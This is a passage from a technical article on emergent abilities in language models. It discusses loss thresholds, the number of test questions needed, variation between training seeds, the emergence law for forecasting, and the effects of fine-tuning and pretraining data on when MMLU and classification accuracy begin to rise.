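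They also trained their own models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of 12 tasks, performance improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese examination C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. On these, performance stayed at the level of guessing until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. For MMLU and C-Eval, they also computed the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. Both improved beyond the guessing level only after the loss fell below about the same value.

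*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for OpenLLaMA, an open family of causal models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a continuous score based on log-probabilities still stayed flat before rising.

These results rule out all-or-nothing credit as the only cause of the MMLU curve, but the answer format may also contribute. A continuous score computed from the letters A to D still requires the model to connect options with letters, and Gu and colleagues found models that performed at chance on MMLU when scored by letter but clearly above chance when scored by option text. Du and colleagues instead attribute the difference between tasks to difficulty. They note that performance on RACE, a reading test with a prompt format similar to MMLU's, improved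 from the start. Performance on the word problems, which have no answer letters, began to improve at the same loss as on MMLU, which also favours their explanation. But the researchers scored those problems only by exact match, after several steps of reasoning, so errors could multiply.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tests grammar without answer letters, by comparing the probabilities a model gives to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. For most grammatical rules, the margin between the two rose over the same part of training as accuracy did, while the model's overall loss fell smoothly. The timing differed between rules. The improvement was therefore concentrated in part of the training run even under a continuous score that takes the wrong option into account. This result concerns training time rather than model size, and continuous scores can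 also differ between training runs of models of the same size. Two reviews, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), conclude that the choice of metric explains some irregular curves but not all of them.

What survives is a bend more than a jump. Du and colleagues describe performance after the threshold as climbing gradually, and Snell and colleagues fit the curve with

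performance = A · max(E − loss, 0) + B,

where B is the level of guessing, E the loss at which improvement begins, and A the slope after that. This function is flat and then rises in a straight line. It still defeats extrapolation, because nothing in the flat part gives away E, but it has no sudden leap to high accuracy.

### Loss thresholds and size thresholds

A loss threshold does not correspond to a fixed number of parameters, because a small model trained for long enough can reach a loss that a larger model trained only briefly does not. Du and colleagues trained their three main models on up to 3 trillion tokens, and all three, including the one with 1.5 billion parameters, began to improve on MMLU at about the same loss. Other models of up to 6 billion parameters, which they trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance.

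If the amount of text is fixed, one threshold can be converted into the other. Du and colleagues use the scaling law

loss(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are positive constants. Setting the loss equal to its threshold η and solving for N gives the size threshold

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

The LLaMA 2 models were all trained on 2 trillion tokens. Snell and colleagues read the models' losses off a published graph as 1.75 for 7 billion parameters, 1.675 for 13 billion, 1.575 for 34 billion and 1.5 for 70 billion. In this family, a task with a loss threshold of 1.6 would have a size threshold between 13 and 34 billion parameters. Training on more text would lower the size threshold but leave the loss threshold unchanged.

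Because loss falls slowly with model size, a small error in the loss threshold produces a large error in the estimated parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that doubling the parameter count multiplies loss by 0.95. If the true threshold is 2.1 rather than 2.2, the model needs almost twice as many parameters to reach it.

Snell and colleagues put the bend for MMLU at a loss of 1.81, and Du and colleagues put it at 2.2, but their set-ups differ, so the values are not comparable. A loss threshold thus better describes when models of one family begin to improve, but it doesn't explain why they begin at that loss.

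### How many questions a test needs

As on RTE, accuracy may be rising slowly where the curve looks flat, but the test is too small to detect it. Suppose a model's true accuracy on four-option questions is 27%, compared with 25% for guessing. The standard error of accuracy from guessing on n questions is √(0.25 × 0.75 / n), or 0.433 / √n.

For a score of 27% to lie 1.96 standard errors above 25%, the test needs (1.96 × 0.433 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,800 questions. However, a model with a true accuracy of 27% will score below 27% about half the time, so a test of this size would miss the improvement in every other attempt. To detect it four times out of five, the two points must also cover 0.84 standard errors of the model's own score:

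n = ((1.96 × 0.433 + 0.84 × 0.444) / 0.02)² ≈ 3,700.

Showing that one model is at 27% and another at 25% takes about 7,500 questions for each, since both scores are now uncertain. (If both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right, fewer will do.) Many common tests are much smaller:

| Test | Questions | Range for 95% of guessing models | How often a true 27% scores above the range |
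|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 24.3 to 25.7 | almost always |
| RACE | 4,934 | 23.8 to 26.2 | 89% |
| C-Eval | 1,346 | 22.7 to 27.3 | 40% |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 21.2 to 28.8 | 18% |
| One MMLU subject | 100 | 16.5 to 33.5 | 7% |

Noise therefore does not explain why scores on MMLU as a whole looked flat across the three smaller GPT-3 models, since a two-point rise would have been visible. But noise could easily hide a slow rise in a single subject.

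Generated answers cause a different problem, because a model with some ability can still score zero. A model that gets each of five digits right a quarter of the time has an exact match of about 0.1%, so it has more than a one-in-three chance of getting none of 1,000 questions right. But since guessing almost never produces a right answer, even a few successes are evidence of ability. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, therefore let a model answer the same question repeatedly until it has been right r times, usually once or twice, and divide r by the number of attempts. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with size.

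The method does not work for multiple choice, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that guesses among four options will soon be right by luck. Lucky guesses also make the 2023 remedy of adding test questions harder to apply to classifiers, because detecting a small gain above the 25% expected from guessing takes thousands of questions. A program can generate any number of addition problems, but people have to write new exam questions.

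### The score that users need

Critics of the metric argument reply that users care about the discontinuous score. A company that sorts complaints needs the right label, and raising that label's log-probability doesn't help if a wrong label is still more probable. Snell and colleagues make this point about practical and political decisions in general. Hu and colleagues add that a smooth alternative metric does not explain why the score of interest suddenly rises.

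This second objection is too strong for arithmetic, because the formula p^L explains the rise in exact match and can be used to forecast it from single-digit accuracy. The objection holds for classifiers, because no such formula converts the log-probability of the right label into accuracy. According to the 2024 paper, predicting accuracy would also require a forecast for each wrong option on each question, and the paper leaves open whether such forecasts are possible.

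The evidence on classifiers therefore supports weaker claims than either side makes in general. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo have shown that a jump in scores need not reflect a sudden change in a model, but their direct evidence on choosing among fixed options is the LaMDA result, which Du and colleagues dispute. Critics of Schaeffer and colleagues have shown, mainly on examination questions with lettered options, that performance can stay flat over a range of model sizes even under a continuous score, and that it then improves gradually.

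The choice of metric also depends on how people use the classifier. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo grant that the best metric may depend on human preferences. Moderators who have time to read 100 comments a day may want the 100 that are most likely to be toxic, which requires a ranking rather than labels. A constant bias toward "not toxic" lowers every comment's toxicity score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, so a small model that labels everything "not toxic" could still rank the most toxic comments highest.

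## Why training runs of the same size differ

Because pretraining is expensive, developers usually train only one model per size, and each point on a typical scaling curve comes from a single run. A run with a different seed starts from different random weights, often reads the text in a different order, and can end up with different abilities. A team at Harvard's Kempner Institute argues, in work released in 2025 and revised in February 2026, that this variation explains many apparent jumps in ability. On some tasks, runs of the same size either succeed or fail, with few results in between, and the share that succeeds changes gradually with size.

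Suppose a successful run scores 90% on a four-option test and a failed run scores 25%, the level of guessing. If a share q of the runs succeeds, average accuracy in percent is

mean = 90q + 25(1 − q).

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Mean accuracy | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 31.5% | 25% |
| Second | 40% | 51% | 25% |
| Third | 60% | 64% | 90% |
| Largest | 90% | 83.5% | 90% |

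The mean rises with each increase in model size. The most common result rises from 25% to 90% between the second and third sizes, although the share of successful runs grows less between those two sizes than at any other step.

A researcher with one run per size sees neither of these curves. Given these shares, about two thirds of these researchers would find a single clean jump, but at different sizes: 19% at the second size, 29% at the third and 19% at the largest. Another 28% would see accuracy fall somewhere as size increases.

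### Hundreds of runs on addition and counting

The Kempner team looked for such splits in small causal models trained from scratch to add numbers. They trained 200 models at each size. In one set of experiments they varied the width of a six-layer network, and in another they varied the depth of a fixed-width network from 1 to 12 layers. The test problems were longer than those in training, and an answer counted only if every digit was right. Each model was tested on 64,000 problems, so the standard error of its score is at most 0.2 percentage points, and chance in the test can't explain large differences between runs.

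At many sizes, some runs solved the longer problems and others failed, with few in between. The split was clearest in networks with 4 or 8 attention heads per layer and in those with 2 or 4 layers. When the team followed one seed at a time across the sizes, some curves rose smoothly and others jumped. The team picked the most extreme examples, but all of them came from the same training procedure.

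The two groups appear fairly suddenly at a size the team calls the minimum capacity for the task. Almost no runs succeed below this size. Some succeed above it, but success becomes the most common result only in considerably larger models. The jump in a typical run therefore occurs at a size well above the one at which the task first becomes learnable.

A counting task shows the lower limit more clearly. The model receives two numbers and has to list every number from the first to the second. Single-layer models of every width were nearly perfect on sequences as long as those in training but failed on sequences twice as long. The team trained 250 models at each size, so even a 1.2% success rate would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

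On the counting task, the average accuracy of four-layer networks first fell as width increased and then recovered. The dip occurred because fewer runs succeeded at the intermediate widths, even though the successful runs kept improving throughout.

### Resetting part of Qwen2.5

Training a real language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost far too much, so for MMLU the team started with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then trained the models further on text mixtures containing from 5% to more than 20% MMLU data. They repeated this 80 times per mixture with different seeds, though a set of tests on the larger model used only 20.

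With 10% MMLU data, the 0.5B runs split into one group with accuracy near 0% and another at or above 25%, while the 1.5B runs all stayed around or above chance. The 0.5B split also appears in the loss on MMLU, where a statistical test rejects a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). Loss on the pretraining text formed one smooth peak across all 80 runs. With 5% MMLU data, MMLU loss also revealed groups among the poor runs that accuracy did not distinguish.

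These results count against a fixed size at which an ability appears, because the same size can produce both kinds of run. They also count against the idea that jumps are only artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring, because the runs still form two groups under a continuous score. For the addition task, the team took the lowest probability a model gave to any correct token in each problem, averaged it across problems, and again found two groups. A weaker version of the threshold idea still holds, because a model needs a minimum capacity, but this threshold is lower than a single run would suggest.

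The MMLU split is weaker evidence of a difference in knowledge than it looks, because the runs in the lower group failed on the answer format. A model that guesses among the four letters scores about 25%, so a score near 0% means that the model isn't answering with a letter. If the classifier had compared only the scores of A, B, C and D, as in the label-word formula, a run with no relevant knowledge would also have scored about 25%, and much of the gap might have closed.

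The loss can also fall when a model learns only the answer format, so it doesn't show whether the model learned more than that. The experiment shows most clearly that learning the format can depend on the random seed.

### Fully pretrained models

The Qwen experiment reset two parts of the network instead of repeating pretraining. Every run kept the same earlier layers, with whatever those layers had learned about law or chemistry, and mainly had to relearn how to turn that knowledge into an answer. Training on MMLU questions also makes the procedure resemble fine-tuning. Full pretraining could produce more or less variation between runs.

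The small Pythia models were pretrained in full, and only some seeds developed the attention patterns for copying a string. Baherwani and colleagues saw similar behaviour in completing patterns and working out which person a sentence refers to. But each of their main tests is a single question, whereas a benchmark has hundreds or thousands.

The same models differ much less on ordinary benchmarks. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues released most of these runs in *PolyPythias* (2025) and found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. The only outliers were two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, and the loss of both had spiked during training. On four harder tests, including WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, models of every size scored at chance, so those tests could not have revealed a split.

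Similar accuracy can hide different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs question by question with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and found values of about 0.5. If two runs would agree on 25% of questions by chance, that means they give the same answer to 62.5% of them. An ability to answer one question can therefore come and go with the seed while the average over many questions barely moves, which reconciles the two Pythia studies.

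In the largest such experiment with full pretraining, described in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, varying only the starting weights. The experiment came close to the range of interest but did not reach it.

| Test | Mean of ten runs | Standard deviation | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
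| MMLU, answer by letter | 25.9 | 0.49 | 25 |
| MMLU, answer by option text | 37.5 | 0.12 | 25 |
| HellaSwag | 70.1 | 0.12 | 25 |
| COPA (100 questions) | 78.8 | 2.04 | 50 |

The ten runs scored almost the same on HellaSwag and on MMLU scored by option text, where the models had clearly learned something. All ten were around chance on MMLU scored by letter, where guessing alone would give a standard deviation of 0.37 percentage points. A single 13B model from the same team improved sharply on this test at about 800 billion tokens. The ten smaller models were trained on far less text, so nobody knows whether they would have improved at the same point in training or at very different points. Training ten runs of the 13B model to that point would take about 6 × 10²³ operations, twice the training compute of the largest GPT-3.

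Evidence from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters is mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight runs of a 1.3B model, even when the data order was fixed, although HellaSwag was fairly stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3B model averaged between 54.0% and 54.5% across tasks, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives MMLU scores of 36.1% to 36.3% for three versions of a 1.6B model. These versions shared the first 90% of their training, so the scores understate how much separate runs would differ.

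Developers can estimate ordinary seed noise from the last checkpoints of a single run, which takes less compute than training several models. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, half with different starting weights and half with different data orders. Benchmarks on which the seeds disagreed more also fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). The method would probably miss a split of the runs into two groups, though, because a run that has failed to learn a task can score steadily at chance across checkpoints.

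None of these experiments included many seeds at the sizes where the best-known jumps occurred, such as GPT-3's on MMLU or PaLM's on WiC, so those jumps may be partly luck. The 7B models' scores varied little on tests they had already learned, which suggests that luck matters less once a model is well past the threshold, but this is weak evidence about models close to it.

### Seeds in fine-tuning

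Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 625 times on each of three small GLUE tasks and 225 times on SST-2. They changed only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the new classification head, which has 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights. On RTE and on MRPC, the paraphrase task, the runs formed two groups, one of which scored near what a model would get by always giving the more common answer. The standard deviation across runs was 6.9 points on RTE and 0.3 on SST-2, which has 27 times as many training examples. The best RTE run reached 77.3%, about 7 points above earlier published results for the same model.

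Such a split can occur even when the model is not close to its minimum capacity. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) found that the failed runs had not even learned their training examples. The loss in these runs stayed near 0.69, the value for a model that gives both labels a probability of 50%. The gradients, which the optimizer uses to update the weights, had almost vanished in the lower layers.

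The fix was to train for 20 passes instead of 3 and restore a correction that BERT's original training code had left out. The correction shrinks the first 100 or so updates to less than a third of the size they would have without it. Over 25 seeds, mean accuracy on RTE rose from 50.9% to 67.3%, and the standard deviation on CoLA fell from 25.6 points to 1.8. BERT-base, with a third of the parameters, had shown no such instability, so the larger model failed more often, the opposite of the pattern in the addition experiment.

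Researchers who find two groups should therefore try other training settings before attributing the split to model size. In the addition experiment, all the models had converged on their training problems, so failure to learn the training data does not explain the split. For the reset Qwen models, longer training might still eliminate the split.

Failed runs also turn up in recent work. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds per task. On the SuperGLUE copy of RTE, accuracy averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points (the paper calls it a variance, but its formula takes the square root). Three runs at 84.5% and two at 47.3%, the score for always giving the less common answer, would produce these figures. Two failed runs are the likely explanation, because their runs on the GLUE copy averaged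 84.0%. In that case, none of the five models scored close to the 69.6% average.

Training runs of causal models can split in the same way. Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026), in *Below the Noise Floor*, fine-tuned a 1.5B Qwen model to choose the right function for a request. With ordinary training, accuracy averaged 82.6% over six seeds, and no run collapsed. When they also trained the model to match a larger model's scores, the five runs ended at 31.5, 48.7, 62.2, 81.1 and 82.0%. With 111 test questions and so few seeds, the exact rates mean little.

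Pretraining also adds variation. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT-base 25 times and fine-tuned each copy five times. The original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies on most GLUE tasks, but it scored higher than all of them on QQP. Small changes in the training recipe may also have contributed to that difference.

Runs with similar accuracy on the usual test set can differ greatly on other data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), 100 copies of BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples. On the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. MNLI contains too few such pairs to force a model to use word order, so whether it does can depend on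 the random seed.

The Kempner team found the same kind of divergence in grammar. They trained 80 small models per setting to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both the correct rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, and a wrong rule, which moves the first auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the wrong rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On sentences where the rules give different questions, three-layer models clustered around 70%, and few applied either rule consistently. Six-layer models were more consistent, but the seed still determined which rule they followed, so most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%.

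## What moves the threshold

OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters, prompted with five solved examples, does no better than guessing on MMLU at any stage of its training. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, the same model beats guessing. A change in the model, its training or the method can therefore move the size threshold.

### The emergence law

Snell and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moves the threshold. They tested checkpoints of three OpenLLaMA models (3, 7 and 13 billion parameters) on MMLU, CommonsenseQA, the grammar task CoLA, and the math word problems in GSM8K. They prompted every checkpoint with five to seven solved examples, then fine-tuned it on the full training data for each test. They also fine-tuned the 3B checkpoints on random subsets of that data.

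On MMLU and GSM8K, fine-tuned accuracy followed the same kind of curve as prompted accuracy, flat at first and then rising in a straight line. But the bend came at a higher pretraining loss, which means in a weaker model, and more training examples moved it further. Checkpoints of different sizes with the same loss behaved alike. The emergence law describes this by letting the position of the bend, E, depend on the number of training examples, D:

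accuracy = B + A · max(E(D) − L, 0), where E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C.

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is chance-level performance, and A is the slope after the bend. The remaining constants, k, α and C, describe how the bend moves.

Suppose that k = 0.004, α = 2 and C = 1.8, with natural logarithms, and that accuracy starts at 25% and rises by 10 points for every 0.1 of loss below the bend. (These values are invented for illustration.) Three models then score as follows:

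| Examples | Bend at a loss of | Model with loss 2.05 | Loss 1.95 | Loss 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, in the prompt | 1.81 | 25% | 25% | 31% |
| 500, fine-tuning | 1.95 | 25% | 25% | 45% |
| 3,500, fine-tuning | 2.07 | 27% | 37% | 57% |
| 14,000, fine-tuning | 2.16 | 36% | 46% | 66% |

A researcher whose models all have a loss of 1.95 or more sees only guessing in the first row. But with enough of these checkpoints, the researcher can locate the bend for several training-set sizes, and three bends are enough to solve for k, α and C. Setting D to 5, the number of examples in the prompt, then gives a forecast that the bend for prompted models will occur at a loss of 1.81, in models that nobody has trained yet. Snell and colleagues fit all the constants at once and give more weight to small training sets, which are closest to the prompted case. They also allow for a slight rise in the flat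 part after fine-tuning, because a model can learn which answers are common. On GSM8K, always giving the most common training answer scores 2.6%.

There is no theoretical reason for five examples in a prompt to have the same effect as five examples used for fine-tuning. Treating them as equivalent makes little difference in practice because the curve is nearly flat for so few examples. In the illustration, setting D to 1 or 50 moves the forecast only to 1.80 or 1.86.

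To test the law, they fitted it to the 3B checkpoints alone and compared its forecasts with the bends they found using the 7B and 13B models:

| Test | Forecast | 90% interval | Actual bend | Compute ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |
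| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |

The last column comes from a further test that removed later 3B checkpoints until the forecast failed. On MMLU, forecasts succeeded using models trained with about 10²² operations, and the first checkpoint past the bend took about 5 × 10²² operations to train.

A forecast counts as successful if the loss it predicts is within 0.1 of the loss at the actual bend, which is a generous margin. In the LLaMA 2 family, loss falls by 0.1 between 13 and 34 billion parameters, so a successful forecast could be wrong about size by a factor of two or more, an error as large as the lead on CommonsenseQA and CoLA. The errors in the table are smaller than 0.1, but the 90% intervals miss the actual bend on two of the four tests.

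The fit can also depend on which training examples are drawn. Snell and colleagues used two random subsets of each size. The error on CommonsenseQA was 0.035 with only one subset of each size and 1.557 with only the other. They note that, for abilities that have already begun to improve, OpenAI has made forecasts for models using a thousand times more compute.

For APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which all the LLaMA 2 models solve almost nothing, the law predicts that performance will start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A different way of estimating the uncertainty widens the range to between 225 and 830 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters, so the prediction remains untested.

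### Whether fine-tuning reveals or teaches

The law describes how fine-tuning moves the bend, but not whether it does so by bringing out an ability the model already has or by teaching a new one. Snell and colleagues leave the question open, and their MMLU runs are poorly suited to answering it. MMLU has no official training set, so they trained on its roughly 14,000 test questions and measured accuracy on the separate validation questions. Both sets cover the same 57 subjects, so the models could have learned facts about law or chemistry along with the answer format.

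Some of their other experiments narrow the possibilities. Removing the five solved examples from the prompt barely moved the bend on MMLU. Prefix tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged as prompt tuning does, also barely moved it, although it did help models already past the bend. LoRA moved the bend about as far as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. A rank-1 change to a 3,000-by-3,000 matrix has only 6,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 9 million for the whole matrix.

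Prefix tuning, which trains a prompt, didn't help the small model, so the bend seems to depend on a change in the weights, though a fairly simple change is enough. Such a change is more likely to have taught the model to answer by letter than to have taught it 57 subjects, though it may also have added new facts. The evidence from prefix tuning is weaker than it looks, because longer prefixes made training unstable, and the method may have failed for that reason rather than because no prompt could work.

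A study that kept MMLU's questions out of training gives a clearer answer. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, fine-tuned models on questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks. For models trained before November 2023, they estimated the pretraining compute at which MMLU accuracy starts to rise:

| Multiple-choice examples in fine-tuning | Operations at the threshold |
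|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

The threshold falls by a factor of 23, from about the compute of Pythia-6.9B to that of Pythia-410M. Accuracy also becomes more linear in log compute (R² rises from 0.63 to 0.95).

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then compared 56 pretrained models from before and after that date, allowing for differences in compute. The newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU, but the two groups differed by less than a point when the models answered with the text of an option instead of its letter. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which testers usually score by option text, showed no significant difference. When the researchers rewrote these two tests with lettered options, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points, respectively. Fine-tuning every model on the same multiple-choice data removed the lead on all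 three tests.

The same training data thus closed the gap on school science, everyday scenes and university subjects. Practice in answering by letter explains this much better than new knowledge of all three areas would. On MMLU, fine-tuning mostly teaches the answer format, which lets the model use what it learned in pretraining. Pretraining still sets a limit, because the smallest models stay at chance accuracy even after 64,000 fine-tuning examples.

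This conclusion doesn't apply to GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowers the threshold there too, but they used about 600,000 mathematics examples with 200 million tokens. That is enough to teach a model how to solve problems as well as how to write answers.

### Instruction training by size

Instruction training fine-tunes a model on many tasks at once, each phrased as a written request, so that it can also handle new tasks. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tried it on a Google causal model in five sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 kinds of task and, to test one kind, trained the model only on the others. For example, if a model was tested on whether one sentence follows from another, its instruction training had included no questions of that kind.

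The 137B model improved on most new tasks, and with no solved examples it beat the largest GPT-3 model on 20 of 25 datasets. It gained little on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds almost nothing. The instructions were essential to the improvement, because models trained on the same tasks without them did substantially worse.

Instruction training made the 68B and 137B models better at new tasks but made the models with 8B parameters or fewer worse at them. Wei, Bosma and colleagues suggest that the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity, leaving none for new tasks, but they did not test this explanation.

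Later results make a fixed limit between 8 and 68 billion parameters unlikely. *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* reports large improvements on unseen tasks after fine-tuning several model families, including T5, on up to 1,800 tasks. The smallest T5 models also improved, though much less than the larger ones.

Instruction training has since helped a model smaller than any in the 2021 comparison. In *It's All in The [MASK]*, Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025) trained ModernBERT-Large, a masked language model with 395 million parameters, on 20 million instruction examples with one-token answers. They took the examples from a public collection and left out MMLU.

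Without solved examples, this model scored 43.1% on MMLU. The largest GPT-3 model, with over 400 times as many parameters, had scored 37.7% without examples and 43.9% with five. A model of this size therefore has enough capacity to learn to follow a new classification prompt. But giving one-token answers may require less capacity than writing free text, as the 2021 models had to.

Details of the training recipe also mattered. Training only on the answers gave 37.1%, and using ordinary masked prediction for a fifth of the examples raised this to 41.8%. The best version came from a programming mistake that trained the model to predict the same meaningless marker every time in that fifth of the examples. Clavié and colleagues got the same result with several random seeds. They suspect that the useless examples keep the model from fitting the training tasks too closely.

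The model's results on other tasks were uneven. It scored 85.5 on recognizing whether a research paper's impact statement mentions AI safety risks, a test with only 50 examples. It scored 20.6 on sorting texts into three reading levels, about half the score of a competing model based on RoBERTa-large.

### Pretraining data

Clavié and colleagues gave the same instruction training to two other masked models of similar size. RoBERTa-large, from 2019, reached 33.1% on MMLU, and GTE-en-MLM-Large, which has a modern architecture but less varied training text, reached 36.7%. They conclude that ModernBERT's lead comes mainly from its larger and more varied pretraining data and partly from its architecture. The scores are consistent with this, but the three models differ in too many ways to determine exactly how much each factor contributes. RoBERTa-large comes much closer to ModernBERT when both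 are fine-tuned with ordinary classification heads, so pretraining data seems to matter more for prompted classifiers than for fine-tuned ones.

A comparison of two causal models also suggests that training data can move the threshold. The second version of OpenLLaMA differs from the first mainly in its training text, which includes more filtered web pages and more program code. Snell and colleagues compared the two by their loss on the same collection of web text, since their pretraining losses are not comparable. Version 1 began to improve on MMLU only when its loss fell to 2.226, but version 2 began at 2.318, when it was still somewhat worse at predicting the web text. Version 2 also splits text into different tokens, which affects the loss per token, so the data may not explain the whole difference. The emergence law, fitted only to 3B models, correctly predicted which version would improve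 first.

### Small models after GPT-3

The smaller GPT-3 models were at chance on MMLU in 2020. Models of similar size now score well above it:

| Prompted model | Parameters | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada (2020) | probably 350M | 25.9 |
| GPT-3 Babbage (2020) | probably 1.3B | 24.9 |
| GPT-3 Davinci (2020) | 175B | 43.9 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 360M | 35.8 |
| ModernBERT-Large-Instruct | 395M | 43.1 |
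| Qwen2-0.5B | 500M | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1B | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 59.7 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7B | 48.4 |

Clavié and colleagues reported the last six scores in an early 2025 comparison, taking some of them from other papers. They conclude that their masked model beats causal models of similar size. But Gu and colleagues measured 45.3% for Qwen2-0.5B when it answered by letter after five solved examples, so the ranking depends on the test set-up. The broader change holds regardless of set-up, since Qwen2.5-1.5B beats the largest GPT-3 model by 16 points with less than a hundredth of its parameters.

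Results for sentiment classification are more mixed. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested 38 models on 22 datasets without showing them solved examples. The causal chat models saw a list of labels, each with a symbol, and had to answer with one of the symbols. The table shows average F1 scores, which give every class equal weight.

| Model | Parameters | Sentiment (6 datasets) | Topic (11 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
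| Gemma 3 270M | 270M | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1B | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3B | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4B | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | 600M | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Five of the six sentiment datasets have two classes. If those classes were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.5 and always giving the same label would score 0.33. The first four models are therefore close to guessing, although a prompted RoBERTa-large could do this task in 2020.

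Aarab says the chat models' scores rise sharply between 3 and 8 billion parameters. But most of that rise occurs between models of about the same size. Qwen3-4B scores almost as well as Qwen3-8B, while Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B score far below both. Aarab acknowledges that at 3 to 4 billion parameters, the quality of the base model and its instruction training matters more than size.

Two of the failing models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, labelled 84% and 91% of SST-2 film reviews correctly when Krishna Kumar's prompts included eight solved examples. The failures were on Amazon and Yelp reviews, but SST-2 reviews are unlikely to be easy enough to explain the difference. The failures more likely came from the missing examples and the format of the options.

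The last row of the table also suggests that the threshold depends on the method. A reranker is a model trained to judge how well a document matches a search query. Aarab used the text as the query and a description of each label as a document, then chose the label with the best match. The reranker scores the labels one at a time and never has to connect a label with a symbol. With 600 million parameters, it does far better than chat models five times its size, though its training on matching texts probably helps too.

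### Test questions in the training data

Some of the improvement since 2020 could come from memorized test data. Film reviews and exam questions from the standard tests have been online for years, often with their answers, and companies rarely publish all their training data. Aarab excluded models whose documentation lists the test datasets as training tasks, but acknowledges that undocumented overlap may remain. Clavié and colleagues avoided most of the usual classification datasets for the same reason.

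Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues distinguish such leaks from "training on the test task", which means preparing a model for a kind of question without showing it the actual test. Developers may add instruction data to pretraining, rewrite text as questions and answers, or choose data by its effect on benchmark scores. These practices aren't cheating, but they move a threshold just as extra parameters do.

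The results suggest that preparation matters more than leaked answers on multiple-choice tests. A model that had memorized HellaSwag's answers should do well on the usual version of the test, in which it scores the text of each option. Newer models had no advantage on that version, and gained one only when the researchers labeled the options with letters. Preparation can also explain the size of the advantage. When the researchers fine-tuned older models on multiple-choice data, these models beat older models without this fine-tuning by 8.6 points on MMLU, slightly more than the newer models' lead.

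This argument covers pretrained models up to 2024 and a few tests. It does not rule out contamination in the sentiment scores, because the training text may contain both the reviews and their labels.

### The falling size for a fixed score

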